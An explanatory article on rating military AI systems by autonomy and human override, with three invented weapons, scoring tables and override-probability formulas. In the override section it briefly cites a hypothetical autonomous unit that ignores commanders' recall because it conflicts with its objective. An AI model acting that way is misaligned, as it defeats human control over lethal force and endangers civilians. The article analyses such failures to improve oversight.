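# Human override and degree of autonomy as criteria for rating military AI systems

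## What the two criteria measure

Military AI includes weapons that can find and attack targets on their own and software that only advises the people who carry out attacks. Defence ministries, the lawyers who review new weapons and the diplomats who negotiate limits on them need to sort these systems by risk, and two criteria recur in the schemes they use. Degree of autonomy is how much of a task, especially selecting and attacking targets, a system carries out without human input. Human override means that a person rejects, corrects or stops a system's output before it takes effect.

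A system that only gives advice may well be riskier than one that acts alone, if the one that acts alone rarely errs and the officers who receive the advice seldom question it. A rater who looks only at autonomy will still rate the system that acts alone as riskier. The harm from a bad recommendation depends on how often somebody catches it, which can't be determined from a description of the software.

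### Weapons and advisory software

The U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), also called Directive 3000.09, is the usual starting point for defining an autonomous weapon. It defines one as a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Selecting a target and engaging it with force are the critical functions. Autonomy in other functions, such as navigation, does not make a weapon autonomous in this sense.

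The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war, uses almost the same definition. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) also explains that sensors register heat, shape, movement or a radar signal, and a match with a general "target profile" triggers the strike. The person who activated the weapon therefore does not know which object it will hit, or exactly when and where. This process does not require AI, and the ICRC counts mines as unsophisticated autonomous weapons, whereas the Pentagon excludes them from its directive.

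The wording of the critical functions is still unsettled. Government experts meeting under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) debated it in 2025, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*. Their working draft from that December, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), uses the three verbs "identify", "select" and "engage". A weapon that left identification to a person but selected and engaged targets itself would arguably fall outside this longer list.

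It can also be hard to tell whether an operator has selected a target. The Pentagon calls a weapon semi-autonomous if it engages only individual targets, or a specific group of targets, that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes a hard case in which a brigade sends a drone swarm against a formation that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier, and the tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives. If the drones go looking for them one by one, it is unclear whether the operator's original selection still covers what they hit.

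A decision-support system is software that analyses data or recommends actions, such as striking a particular target, and leaves the decision to a person. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) compares these systems with autonomous weapons across a targeting cycle that runs from setting goals, through drawing up target lists, to the attack and the assessment afterwards. Autonomous weapons operate during the attack, while decision-support systems can be used at any stage. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a combatant attacks unless something prevents it, but the same mistake by a decision-support system leads to harm only if a person believes the output and acts on it.

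The same equipment can fall on either side of this line. Blanchard and Bruun give the example of the American Patriot missile system, which has a manual mode, where the operator decides whether to engage, and an "auto-fire" mode, where the system engages by itself. Sometimes policy determines which side a system falls on. The defence company Anduril markets its Altius drone as having an operator who supervises and can intervene, yet its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator makes the final decision on each target, as Just Security reports. A rating therefore has to specify a mode of use as well as a product.

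### Three invented systems

Three invented systems make these distinctions easier to hold on to.

System A is a loitering munition, a small aircraft with a warhead that circles until it finds a target. It picks out vehicles within a set area, shows its operator the intended target, and strikes after an eight-second veto window unless the operator cancels the attack.

System B is a decision-support system. It recommends 100 targets a shift, and an officer must approve each one.

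System C is a ship's gun that fires automatically at incoming missiles. An operator can halt it.

All three resemble real systems. The ICRC lists certain loitering munitions and close-in guns among the weapons already in use that fit its definition. The closest case to B in Blanchard and Bruun's study is Habsora, an Israeli system that reportedly recommends targets in rapid cycles while a human operator keeps the formal power to authorise strikes.

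Under the Pentagon's definitions, A and C are both operator-supervised autonomous weapons. A's veto does not make it semi-autonomous, because the operator chose an area and a class of object, and the munition selected the vehicle. B on its own is not a weapon. If it were built into a weapon system to cue targets to an operator who selects among them, it would probably make that system semi-autonomous.

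### The person's place, and what can go wrong there

Much of the debate describes human control in terms of a loop. A person in the loop must approve each engagement, as B's officer must approve each target. A person on the loop can intervene, like the operators of A and C. A person out of the loop has no part in the engagement after activation. According to Ukrainian intelligence, Russia's V2U munition can work where radio control is impossible, and it reportedly selects and attacks targets with no operator involved. A's operator would be in much the same position if the radio link failed and the munition kept striking, even though its software would be unchanged.

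These labels are less precise than they sound and have less official standing than many people assume. Horowitz (2025) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the United States has no human-in-the-loop requirement, although officials and commentators often cite one.

The override criterion can also be stricter or looser. The U.S. Department of Defense calls a weapon operator-supervised if its design lets operators intervene and end engagements before "unacceptable levels of damage occur". This definition allows some damage before the engagement ends. A rater who wants to know whether a person can prevent the first wrong strike is using a stricter criterion and should say so.

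Operators may also show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Blanchard and Bruun treat this as a main risk of decision support, along with speed, which leaves less time to look for better information about a target. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, adds that large language models can worsen this bias by presenting wrong information confidently and inventing justifications for it, so that users accept more bad recommendations. Blanchard and Bruun write that, at the extreme, forces end up using an advisory system as a "de facto" autonomous weapon, with an operator who passively approves whatever it recommends.

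Meaningful human control is the broadest term in the field and the hardest to score. It means the human involvement in the use of force that law or ethics requires, and people disagree about what that is. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) notes that the discussion has not reached consensus and that the UN experts now use a different phrase, "context-appropriate human judgement and control". States also disagree about who should define it. Russia's delegate told a preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* in September 2026 that Russia wants to leave the forms of control to each state.

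Override is only one part of such control. A commander who restricts A to a small area for twenty minutes, on a day when no civilians are there, has exercised a good deal of control before the munition takes off, and measuring the eight-second veto would not capture it.

### The legal background

A wrong output matters largely because of two rules of international humanitarian law, the law of war. One of them, distinction, requires the parties to a conflict to tell civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives at all times, and to attack only combatants and military objectives. A target's status can change between activation and strike. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to civilian use. An incoming missile remains a military objective,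 so the legal status of C's targets is much more stable than that of A's, at least if A's target profile includes ordinary trucks.

Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected incidental harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. This judgement depends on the circumstances of the particular attack. In the ICRC's view, whoever activates a weapon like A must make the judgement beforehand for every strike the weapon might carry out. The officer using B can make it for each target separately, but may rely on the software's assessment of who is nearby.

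Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions also obliges its parties to determine, before using a new weapon, means or method of warfare, whether it would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. A and C plainly need such a review. Blanchard and Bruun write that it is less clear whether B does, although the ICRC has argued that software which influences how forces use their weapons is a "method" of warfare and so needs review.

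### What a rating decides

A rating is worth the effort only if something depends on it, often the system's approval. Under the American directive, three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding.

The degree of autonomy can also determine how much scrutiny a weapon receives. The Pentagon exempts semi-autonomous weapons from this senior review, along with operator-supervised weapons that defend a crewed ship against sudden or massed attack and target objects rather than people. C would probably qualify, but A would not because it goes out looking for vehicles, even though an operator supervises it too. The exemption depends on the weapon's design and purpose, and sets no minimum for how often the operator must catch an error. These categories may change. In 2026 the White House ordered the Pentagon to review and update the directive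 within 90 days, according to Just Security.

A system's rating can determine how hard its tests must be. Every American weapon under the directive has to go through realistic testing, even if it is exempt from the senior review. Where the review applies, the standard of proof has to match the potential consequences of an unintended engagement. For decision support software, CSET recommends examinations for operators involved in lethal operations and regular certification of the units that use it.

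The last possible consequence is prohibition. The ICRC supports a ban in the UN experts' July 2026 draft on using autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit as the law requires. It has also asked states to ban any autonomous weapon that is triggered by the presence of a person. This second proposed ban would cover a munition that targeted people instead of vehicles, however long an operator had to veto an attack, so override would not affect its rating.

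### Why the criteria overlap and where they separate

More autonomy usually leaves less room to intervene. Each function handed to the machine removes a point when someone had to look at the target, and the machine often works faster than a person can follow. Autonomy also changes what happens when the person does nothing. If the person responsible falls asleep, A's munition still strikes, whereas B's targets don't get approved. So a rater who knows only the degree of autonomy can make a fair first guess about override.

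This is only a guess, though. B has the lowest autonomy of the three systems and, in principle, the greatest opportunity for human intervention. In an eight-hour shift without breaks, an officer reviewing 100 recommendations has 4 minutes 48 seconds for each, 36 times A's veto window. But an officer who has come to trust the software may spend a few seconds on each and approve them all.

The useful quantity is the override probability, the chance that someone stops or corrects a wrong output before it takes effect. With it, the comparison at the start becomes simple arithmetic:

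expected wrong attacks = number of outputs × error rate × (1 − override probability)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5 of B's 100 recommendations in a shift are wrong and the officer catches one of them, so four wrong targets go forward. Suppose also that a weapon that acts alone, with nobody to catch its mistakes, makes one wrong attack in 100 engagements. For B to do as well, its officer would have to catch four of the five errors, an override probability of 0.8.

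This calculation is crude because it assumes that forces attack every target the officer approves, that all wrong attacks are equally bad, and that error rates from testing also apply in the field, where an enemy is trying to deceive the sensors. It still shows that the advisory system can be the more dangerous one, and that which system is more dangerous can depend on a number that describes the officer and the working conditions more than the machine.

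For C, the two criteria differ in the opposite direction. The gun selects targets and fires without anyone's approval, so it rates high on any measure of autonomy, yet halting it may take only a switch. The ICRC notes that militaries have for years used supervised guns of this kind, whose users can cancel or suspend an attack. A rater should be careful about how much credit to give for the switch. It will stop the next burst, but it is harder to establish whether the operator will realise in time that the "missile" on the screen is a friendly aircraft. Halting also carries a risk, because an operator who stops the gun at every doubt will prevent nearly all wrong shots but will sooner or later let a missile through to the ship.

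## Rating the degree of autonomy

A weapon can need different amounts of human help to steer, avoid obstacles, search for targets and decide when to fire. A single score for the whole machine mixes important functions with ones that hardly matter. Two drones might get similar scores even though one flies itself but leaves aiming and firing to a pilot, while the other is flown by hand but picks its own target. A rating works better when it covers one function in one mode of use, such as target selection in automatic mode.

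### One function, in one mode

Conn, Assaad and Tessier (2025), in *An Approach for Assessing Autonomous and AI-Enabled Capabilities within Weapons Systems*, argue that autonomous weapons are not a class of weapon, as chemical weapons or landmines are, because designers can add autonomous capabilities to virtually any weapon. It is hard to say after which addition a weapon stops being under human control. Some capabilities, such as planning a robot's route, are uncontroversial, but using facial recognition to pick out people to attack is highly controversial. Conn and colleagues propose that developers record each capability under eleven headings, including its intended uses, its known risks, the outside networks it depends on and the training its users need.

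Rating functions one at a time misses how they affect each other. An error in one component can cause errors in others, and a drone that navigates well can use facial recognition on people whom the same software could never reach at a checkpoint. The proposed record therefore also covers how capabilities interact. A rater should likewise assess the combination after scoring the parts.

How finely to divide the work is partly a matter of convenience. In *Dimensions of Autonomous Decision-making*, a study for the U.S. Navy by the research centre CNA, Stumborg, Roh and Rosen (2021) use eleven steps: search, detection, tracking, identification, cueing, prioritisation, selection, engagement timing, terminal guidance, engagement and damage assessment. They say another list would work just as well if everyone involved used the same one. A rating of autonomy shouldn't give all these steps equal weight.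 When an officer chooses a ship as the target and the missile guides itself towards it for the last few seconds, terminal guidance is automated but selection is still done by a person.

A system's autonomy rating should reflect its operating mode as much as its function. The Patriot system, for example, needs one rating for manual mode and another for auto-fire. *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (2026), a design for the Brazilian armed forces, similarly ties autonomy to the type of use. In administrative work, the software agent could query and combine non-sensitive data fairly freely. For an operational commander, it could propose courses of action, subject to approval. For a tactical unit that gave it live sensor data, it could provide only alerts and suggestions.

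### Where advice shades into action

In their comparison for SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, Blanchard and Bruun also ask how general the human decision is. The user of an autonomous weapon decides in advance to attack, for example, a type of vehicle, and the weapon applies that decision to a particular vehicle. With a decision support system, a person decides whether to attack the particular vehicle.

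Decision-support software can describe what is there, forecast what an enemy will do, or recommend an action. A program that flags interesting drone footage leaves more of the work to its user than one that nominates a building for attack, even though both only advise.

The line between decision support and an autonomous weapon blurs because much of what determines a system's role lies outside its software. Blanchard and Bruun point to its connections with other equipment and the rules on who may authorise what. In some experimental programmes, engineers have connected decision support to live fire-control systems so that it can cue a weapon automatically. An officer's approval may then be the only step between a recommendation and a shot. If the organisation also presses officers to approve quickly, the system can, with no change to its code, become the de facto autonomous weapon that Blanchard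 and Bruun warn about.

When an officer approves everything, a rater could either raise the system's autonomy score, on the grounds that the human input has become a formality, or lower its override score. Doing both would penalise the same weakness twice. Lowering the override score is cleaner, because the officer and the software still divide the work in the same way, but the officer does their part less well.

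### The ten levels

Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published the best-known autonomy scale in 1978 in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*. Most people now use a reworded version from *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), by Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens. The table paraphrases that version. Its right-hand column is not part of the original scale.

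| Level | What the computer does | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | No action follows |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options | No action follows |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | No action follows |
| 4 | Suggests one option | No action follows |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | No action follows |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | The action goes ahead |
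| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | The action goes ahead |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request | The action goes ahead |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to | The action goes ahead |
| 10 | Decides everything and acts, ignoring the person | The action goes ahead |

For weapons, the largest step is from level 5, where the system acts only if the operator approves, to level 6, where it acts unless the operator objects. Levels 7 to 10 differ mainly in what the operator learns afterwards, which matters for an investigation but comes too late to help whoever was in the targeted vehicle.

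Much of this scale already measures override. At level 5 a person can prevent an action by withholding approval, and at level 6 by using a veto. At level 7 the person cannot prevent it beforehand. System A, the hypothetical loitering munition, belongs at level 6 because it has an eight-second veto window. If an engineer removed the veto, A would move up to level 7, even though it would still search for, choose and strike targets in the same way. A rater who gives A a lower autonomy score because of the veto and also credits the veto under override has counted it twice.

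The scale also does not measure how good the veto is. In the 1978 wording of level 6, the computer informs the person in plenty of time to stop the action, while the 2000 version allows only a restricted time. Neither version explicitly distinguishes eight seconds from eight minutes, though eight seconds satisfies the later wording and quite possibly fails the earlier one.

System C, the ship's gun, fits the scale even less well. It fires and the crew sees that it has fired, which is level 7, but an operator can also halt it, and the scale has no level for stopping an action already under way. System B, the software that recommends targets, is at level 4 if the officer's approval only passes a target to the people who plan the strike, and at level 5 if the approval itself launches the strike.

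It is tempting to turn these levels into scores by spreading them evenly between 0 and 1, so that level 1 becomes 0 and level 10 becomes 1:

score = (level − 1) / 9

B would then get 0.33 or 0.44, A 0.56 and C 0.67. The order is sensible, but the distances between the scores mean very little because the levels are ranks. The formula treats the step from 5 to 6, which determines whether a weapon fires when its operator is distracted, as equal to the step from 8 to 9, which affects a notification.

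### Splitting the task into stages

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens saw that a single scale could not describe a whole system, so their paper's main proposal was to divide the work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying out an action. Each stage can have its own level of automation, so a system's rating is a profile of four levels.

In targeting, acquisition means pointing sensors and registering objects, analysis means working out what the objects are and where they are going, decision means choosing a target, and action means attacking it. System B is highly automated in acquisition and analysis, but it only suggests targets and takes no part in the attack. System C is highly automated in all four stages. System A resembles C, except that its operator has a moment to object between decision and action.

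In their worked example, a future air traffic control system, the three researchers favoured a great deal of automation for gathering and analysing information. For decisions with more than low risk, they wanted the computer to go no further than suggesting an option, because controllers who merely watch a machine decide may lose track of the traffic, trust the machine too much and let their own skills fade.

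B follows this advice almost exactly, yet it is still the kind of system that worries Blanchard and Bruun. The profile makes the officer's decision look separate from the earlier analysis, but the officer sees only the 100 targets that B has proposed, described in B's terms. If the analysis has labelled a bakery as a weapons store, the officer is told it is a weapons store. High automation in the early stages can therefore shape a decision that is formally human. The profile does show this early automation, which a single level for the decision would hide.

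### Adding the mission and the surroundings

The U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) took a different approach in the 2000s with Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems, or ALFUS. This framework has three axes: mission complexity, environmental complexity, and independence from human help. In the detailed method, raters break a mission into subtasks, score each subtask on every axis, and combine the scores. A summary scale runs from 0, for remote control, to 10, for a machine that handles the hardest missions in the hardest environments with almost no human help.

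This approach is attractive because the rating takes context into account. A vehicle that crosses an empty car park unaided shows much less autonomy than one that crosses a busy city unaided. The same machine can receive different ratings for different missions, which fits the principle of rating a function in a given use.

The combined score can mislead as a measure of risk, though, because ALFUS describes capability and a high score counts as an achievement. C has a narrow task, hitting fast objects that approach a ship, often over open water, so it might get a middling total even though it fires without human approval. A rater who wants to know how much the machine does without a person should use the human independence axis alone. The other two axes are still worth recording because they affect how often the machine will go wrong.

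Human independence in ALFUS depends partly on how much time and effort operators spend on the machine. A veto that an operator seldom uses takes little time or effort, so A could score high on this axis even with a veto in place. The axis comes closer to what a separate autonomy criterion needs than level 6 on the older scale does.

### How a person describes the target

All these methods leave the word "select" rather vague. Panwar (2024), in a chapter of *Responsible Use of AI in Military Systems*, points out that it can mean two things. A machine could draw up its own list of what to destroy, or it could find whatever matches a person's description. He thinks a responsible state would allow only the second, and he sorts cases of the second kind by how specific the description is.

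With an explicit description, a person specifies one or more particular targets. The person can identify a fixed target by its location and a moving one by something unique to it, such as the electronic signature of one mobile radar. With a parameterised description, the person specifies a class of object and limits on place and time, for example enemy tanks in a given area during a given period. The weapon then has to recognise members of the class and may have to choose which to hit first.

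Target descriptions can be looser than this. Panwar thinks a weapon that attacks any enemy tank anywhere in the battlespace may well be technically feasible, but that responsible states should not accept it. The loosest description would be an instruction to attack everything that contributes to the enemy's fighting power, which amounts to letting the weapon decide what counts as a target. Panwar wrote that this would need artificial general intelligence and was still fantasy. But software can accept such an instruction long before it can follow it reliably, so a rater should check what the system lets its user enter and not assume that no system belongs in the open-ended category.

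The target description the operator enters can change A's rating even if the munition stays the same. If the operator describes the appearance of one particular command vehicle, a person has selected the target and A only has to find it. If the operator enters "vehicles" and draws a box on a map, A selects the target from the vehicles inside the box. Without the box, A selects from all the vehicles it can reach.

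Panwar also offers a useful test, which is that a responsible description leads the weapon to the same targets that the person who wrote it intended to destroy. For C this is fairly easy, since few things other than missiles fly at a warship at missile speed, although a friendly aircraft may sometimes look like one. For A it depends on the traffic. "Vehicles" may be an adequate description of an armoured column in an empty desert but a terrible one on a road with buses. The wording is the same in both places, so a rater has to know what else in the area would match it.

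### The case against a single level

In *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), the Defense Science Board, a panel of outside experts that advises the Department of Defense, recommended that the department stop debating levels of autonomy. The board argued that levels draw attention to the computer and away from how the computer and its operator work together. It also noted that a system can be at several levels at once, because people delegate some functions while keeping others. It wanted designers to work out which decisions people should make and which machines should make, across the phases of a mission and up and down the chain of command.

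Stumborg and colleagues took a different approach but reached a similar view. They use the word "degree" because autonomy is a spectrum and "level" suggests fixed bands, and they write that trying to define such bands impedes progress. They extracted 4,641 concerns about autonomous systems from almost 200 documents, ranging from military doctrine to publications by groups that want a ban. They then removed duplicates and anything that was not a legal or ethical concern about autonomy, phrased the remaining 565 "risk elements" as questions, and sorted them into 13 dimensions.

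Degree of autonomy is only one of the 13. The others are:

- shared terminology
- continuous legal accountability
- whether the task needs autonomy at all
- command and control
- the presence of protected people and objects
- records kept before operations
- records kept during operations
- teamwork between people and machines
- the adequacy of testing
- training
- the duration and geographic extent of the mission
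- civil and natural rights

A commander who reads "level 6" learns next to nothing about most of these.

Even under the criterion "degree of autonomy", most of the questions are about whether people can change that degree. They include whether an operator can raise or lower it during an operation, whether the operator can do this separately for each function, and whether a commander can reduce it on a platform that carries more ammunition, since a mistake could then do more damage. On this view, a system with a fixed, moderate degree of autonomy could be a worse choice than one with a higher maximum that its operator can turn down.

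The list's weakness is that it doesn't lead to a decision. Stumborg and colleagues left the 565 elements unranked because the importance of each depends on the operation, and they treat them as things to consider, not as requirements. A reviewer who finds 500 satisfactory answers and 65 unsatisfactory ones therefore still doesn't know whether to approve the weapon. Some of the questions also don't easily meet the team's own "measurable and testable" standard, such as whether the operator "fully" understands the difference between an automatic and an autonomous system.

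### Judging behaviour

In *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) object to labels such as "human in the loop" and "fully autonomous" as poor descriptions of what systems do in practice. Strict definitions can leave out both a loitering munition that switches between a mode in which a person authorises each strike and one in which the software carries it out, and a system that advises commanders and so shapes lethal decisions without executing them.

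Setting the bar for "autonomous" very high makes this problem worse. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, 2026) gives the example of an older definition from Britain's defence ministry, which required a system to be "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". Hardly anything met that standard, so the ministry could say that it had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any. The field also has no accepted benchmark for deciding objectively whether a weapon is fully autonomous, as Hepworth and colleagues note.

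Simmons-Edler and colleagues propose extra oversight for any system that meets two conditions. First, the system must need machine learning to work, and that machine learning must bring risks particular to AI, such as misidentifying targets in unfamiliar terrain or getting worse after deployment. Second, the system must contribute to decisions or advice on lethal force, with or without human oversight. They want regulators to support the extra oversight with evidence of performance, including stress tests in conditions that differ from the training data, because a model that learned to recognise vehicles in forests may fail in a desert.

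This changes which of the three invented systems would qualify for extra oversight. B would qualify despite its low autonomy, and A would qualify if it recognises vehicles with a neural network. C is the most autonomous of the three, but it would probably not qualify if it tracks missiles by fixed rules.

Whether that is the right result depends on how much the technique matters. Conn and colleagues think that AI alone does not make a function ethically problematic, and they cite anti-personnel mines as troubling devices that use no AI. Simmons-Edler and colleagues reply, in effect, that older automated weapons behave predictably and already have rules. Both points can be true, since a mine is predictable but can't distinguish a soldier from a child. But this shows that the proposal is less purely about behaviour than its authors suggest. "Uses machine learning" is also a label, and only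 evidence from testing would justify treating two systems differently.

### Why approval bodies still want categories

Officials often have to decide which weapons need review by a senior committee before there is any behaviour to judge. Under the American directive, the first approval comes before formal development, when reviewers have a design and a stated purpose but no field data. They can still apply a category such as "semi-autonomous" to a design. Two offices also have a reasonable chance of classifying the same weapon the same way if they use such a category, but not if they use a list of 565 questions.

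To keep his model simple, Panwar gives autonomy two main values, fully autonomous and semi-autonomous, with a special case for weapons that continue to learn after deployment. These values help determine which of his five risk levels a weapon receives. He counts a weapon with a supervising operator as fully autonomous because supervision is hard to exercise when a battle is fast and unpredictable. That reason concerns override, though a rater may still agree with the classification.

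He also argues that separate levels of risk are meaningful only if they lead to different safeguards. That seems right for autonomy too. A committee with two procedures has little use for ten levels, because most arguments over whether a weapon is at level 7 or 8 would not change what the committee does.

Lundgren and Wood's account of definitions helps to explain why the two camps fail to address each other's arguments. Some definitions are meant to capture what a thing really is, while others only need to be good enough for a particular purpose. Lundgren and Wood propose a basic definition to which users add the details their purpose requires. Two values are enough for sending a weapon to the right committee, but not for estimating how it might go wrong, because they put A, C and a munition with no radio link in the same category.

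Simple categories also reward developers for designing systems to qualify for the category with the lighter review. Adding an approval button can change a weapon's classification from autonomous to semi-autonomous, whether or not the operator will have the time and information to use the button well. An approval body that relies on categories therefore needs a separate measure of how much control the button gives the operator.

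### Scores for the three systems

A score between 0 and 1 is more detailed than a choice between two categories and simpler than a set of 565 questions. The method here is a simple illustration. It rates three functions, each from 0, if a person does it, to 1, if the machine does it without human input. Finding and identifying objects has a weight of 0.2. The critical functions, selecting and engaging targets, have a weight of 0.4 each because they determine who or what gets hit.

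The score for target selection follows Panwar's types of description. It is 0 if a person picks the individual target, 0.5 if a person sets a class of object within an area and a time, 0.75 if there is a class but no limits on area or time for the particular attack, and 1 if the machine draws up its own target list. The ability to veto or halt an attack does not lower the score, because it is rated under override.

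| Function | Weight | A: loitering munition | B: target recommendations | C: ship's gun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and identifying | 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Selecting | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Engaging | 0.4 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **Autonomy score** | | **0.8** | **0.2** | **0.9** |

A finds vehicles and strikes them without further input, but its operator has limited the choice to one class of object in one area for one flight. C rates higher for selection because nobody sets the bounds of a particular attack. For as long as the crew leaves the gun on automatic, it chooses among any missiles that come within range. B searches for targets, but a person decides on each one.

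B's score is the easiest to dispute, because someone could argue that choosing which 100 targets an officer sees is already part of selecting. Giving B 0.25 for that function would raise its total to 0.3. Weighting the three functions equally would give about 0.83 for A, 0.33 for B and 0.92 for C. Neither change alters the order of the scores, so a rater can have some confidence in the order, but much less in the second decimal place.

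Changes in use move the scores further. If A's operator enters one particular vehicle as the target, A drops to 0.6, and the Pentagon would probably call it semi-autonomous. If the operator removes the limits on area and time, A rises to 0.9. If an officer must approve each target before C's gun fires, C would score 0.2, the same as B, even though C's barrel and radar are unchanged. By contrast, a rater who halved A's engagement points because of the veto would get 0.6, and would then have to remember not to credit the veto later.

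Raters can't check any of this by watching the weapon. Panwar observes that autonomy, unlike a weapon's other characteristics, may not be visible from outside, and that software can often switch a weapon between modes. An observer who sees C shoot down a missile can't tell whether someone pressed a button first. The score's reliability therefore depends on the rater's access to the system's settings and to the orders governing which of them the crew may use.

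## Rating the capacity to override

The autonomy scores for the three invented systems left out A's eight-second veto window and the switch that halts C. Full marks for override would be too generous for either system, because its operator still has to know when to intervene, be free to do so, and act in time.

### What has to go right

Suppose A, the loitering munition, has mistaken a minibus for a military truck and shows it to the operator as the next target. The operator can save the minibus only if six conditions hold:

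- The operator sees the output, which means that the picture is on the screen and the operator is looking at it.
- The operator recognises that it is wrong.
- The operator has the authority to cancel the strike.
- Enough of the veto window is left to do so.
- The link works in both directions, since it has to bring the picture back and carry the command out.
- The command takes effect, so that the munition breaks off.

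*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar list for human oversight of AI in general. The right information has to be available, and the people overseeing the system have to notice it, interpret it correctly, and be able and authorised to act. The intervention also has to be feasible at that moment. The paper's four cases are hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. Enemies don't routinely try to cut the connection between the overseer and the system in any of these cases, so a military list should include that connection as a separate item.

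An operator can look straight at the minibus and still take it for a truck, so seeing an error and recognising it are separate conditions. Gaube and colleagues describe monitoring as a signal detection task, in which a person gathers cues until there is enough evidence to step in. How much evidence is enough depends partly on what the person already believes. CSET names confirmation bias and recency bias among the risks for users of decision support. Here, an operator who has just watched nine real military trucks go by would be primed to see the minibus as another one.

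Authority also involves more than permission. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) takes four requirements from earlier research: the overseer needs the means to intervene, enough knowledge to see the risk, control over their own conduct (which can be lost through fatigue or drunkenness), and the motivation to do the job properly. A rater who inspects only the equipment will miss the last two. An operator may have the formal right to cancel a strike and still hesitate if superiors treat each cancelled strike as a failure.

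An override command may fail to take effect. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) describes a hypothetical unit that commanders try to recall as a crisis calms down. The system treats the recall as contrary to its objective to "defend at all costs" and carries on. A more ordinary fault, such as a cancel command stuck in a queue behind other messages, would have the same result for the minibus.

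### Four kinds of override

The word "override" covers four actions that put the person in quite different positions.

B's officer can reject a recommendation by not approving it. A's operator has to veto a pending action, which is harder because doing nothing lets the strike go ahead. Aborting an action under way means, for example, steering a munition aside during its final dive or halting C after the first burst, when some of the damage may already have happened. Shutting the system down also stops its correct outputs.

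Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, distinguishes an emergency stop, which ends a process, from an intervention, which changes it for a while and then lets it resume. His example is a car that parks itself. The driver can pause it while small children walk past, take over the steering, or tell it to turn a little earlier this time to avoid the soil around a tree. In case-by-case decisions, a person can similarly reject or modify one result, or change a threshold for that case.

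Most of these options have military counterparts. If C's crew could block fire in one direction for thirty seconds while a friendly helicopter passed, they would be much more likely to use that control than a switch that turned off the whole gun. A rater should therefore record which kinds of override a system offers and rate the one needed to stop the error in question.

When a system offers more than one chance to override, adding the chances together overstates the operator's capacity if the same problem can defeat them all. If A's operator could also wave the munition off during its dive, that second chance would not be independent of the first. A link that was down during the veto window would probably still be down two seconds later, and an operator who had mistaken the minibus for a truck would probably still think it was one.

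### From conditions to a probability

Six separate estimates would be hard to obtain, so the formula groups the conditions into three:

override probability = P(link works) × P(error noticed, given a link) × P(action in time, given both)

Noticing covers seeing the output and recognising the error. Action in time covers authority, the time remaining and whether the command takes effect. Because of the word "given", the second factor is the share of errors that the operator notices while the link works, and the third is the share of those noticed errors that the operator then stops. If a rater measured noticing in a quiet room with no time limit, and reaction time with operators who already knew which target was wrong, the product of the factors would not describe any real situation.

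The values in this table, including the error rates, are invented.

| | A: loitering munition | B: target recommendations | C: ship's gun | B under heavy load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Link works | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Error noticed | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Action in time | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| **Override probability** | **0.24** | **0.36** | **0.06** | **0.09** |
| Wrong outputs per 100 | 5 | 10 | 1 | 10 |
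| Wrong outputs that take effect | 3.8 | 6.4 | 0.94 | 9.1 |

B gets 1.0 for the link because the officer works at the same terminal as the software, and a broken connection would delay the approval without letting an attack through. It gets 0.9 for action because officers may have doubts but defer to a superior, or may realise their mistake just after approving a target. C's switch is wired, but its crew have only seconds to recognise a mistake and halt the gun.

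The last row uses the earlier formula for expected wrong attacks, which gives 5 × (1 − 0.24) = 3.8 for A. B, the only system in which a person approves every case, has the highest override probability and the worst result. Its officer stops 3.6 of the 10 wrong recommendations, far more than anyone stops at A or C, but 6.4 still go forward. C has the best result despite almost no human correction because it seldom errs.

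To match A, B's officer would have to notice about 69% of the errors instead of 40%. B could not match C even if the officer noticed every error, because with a 0.9 probability of acting in time, one wrong target in 100 outputs would still go forward, slightly more than C's 0.94. The remedy for B would therefore have to include better recommendations.

Because the override probability is the product of these factors, it can never be higher than the lowest of them. If C's crew recognised every wrong target instantly, C's override probability would rise only to 0.2. A perfect link would raise A's from 0.24 to 0.3. Spending on a factor that is already high therefore adds little, and a clearer picture of the target would probably help A more than a stronger radio.

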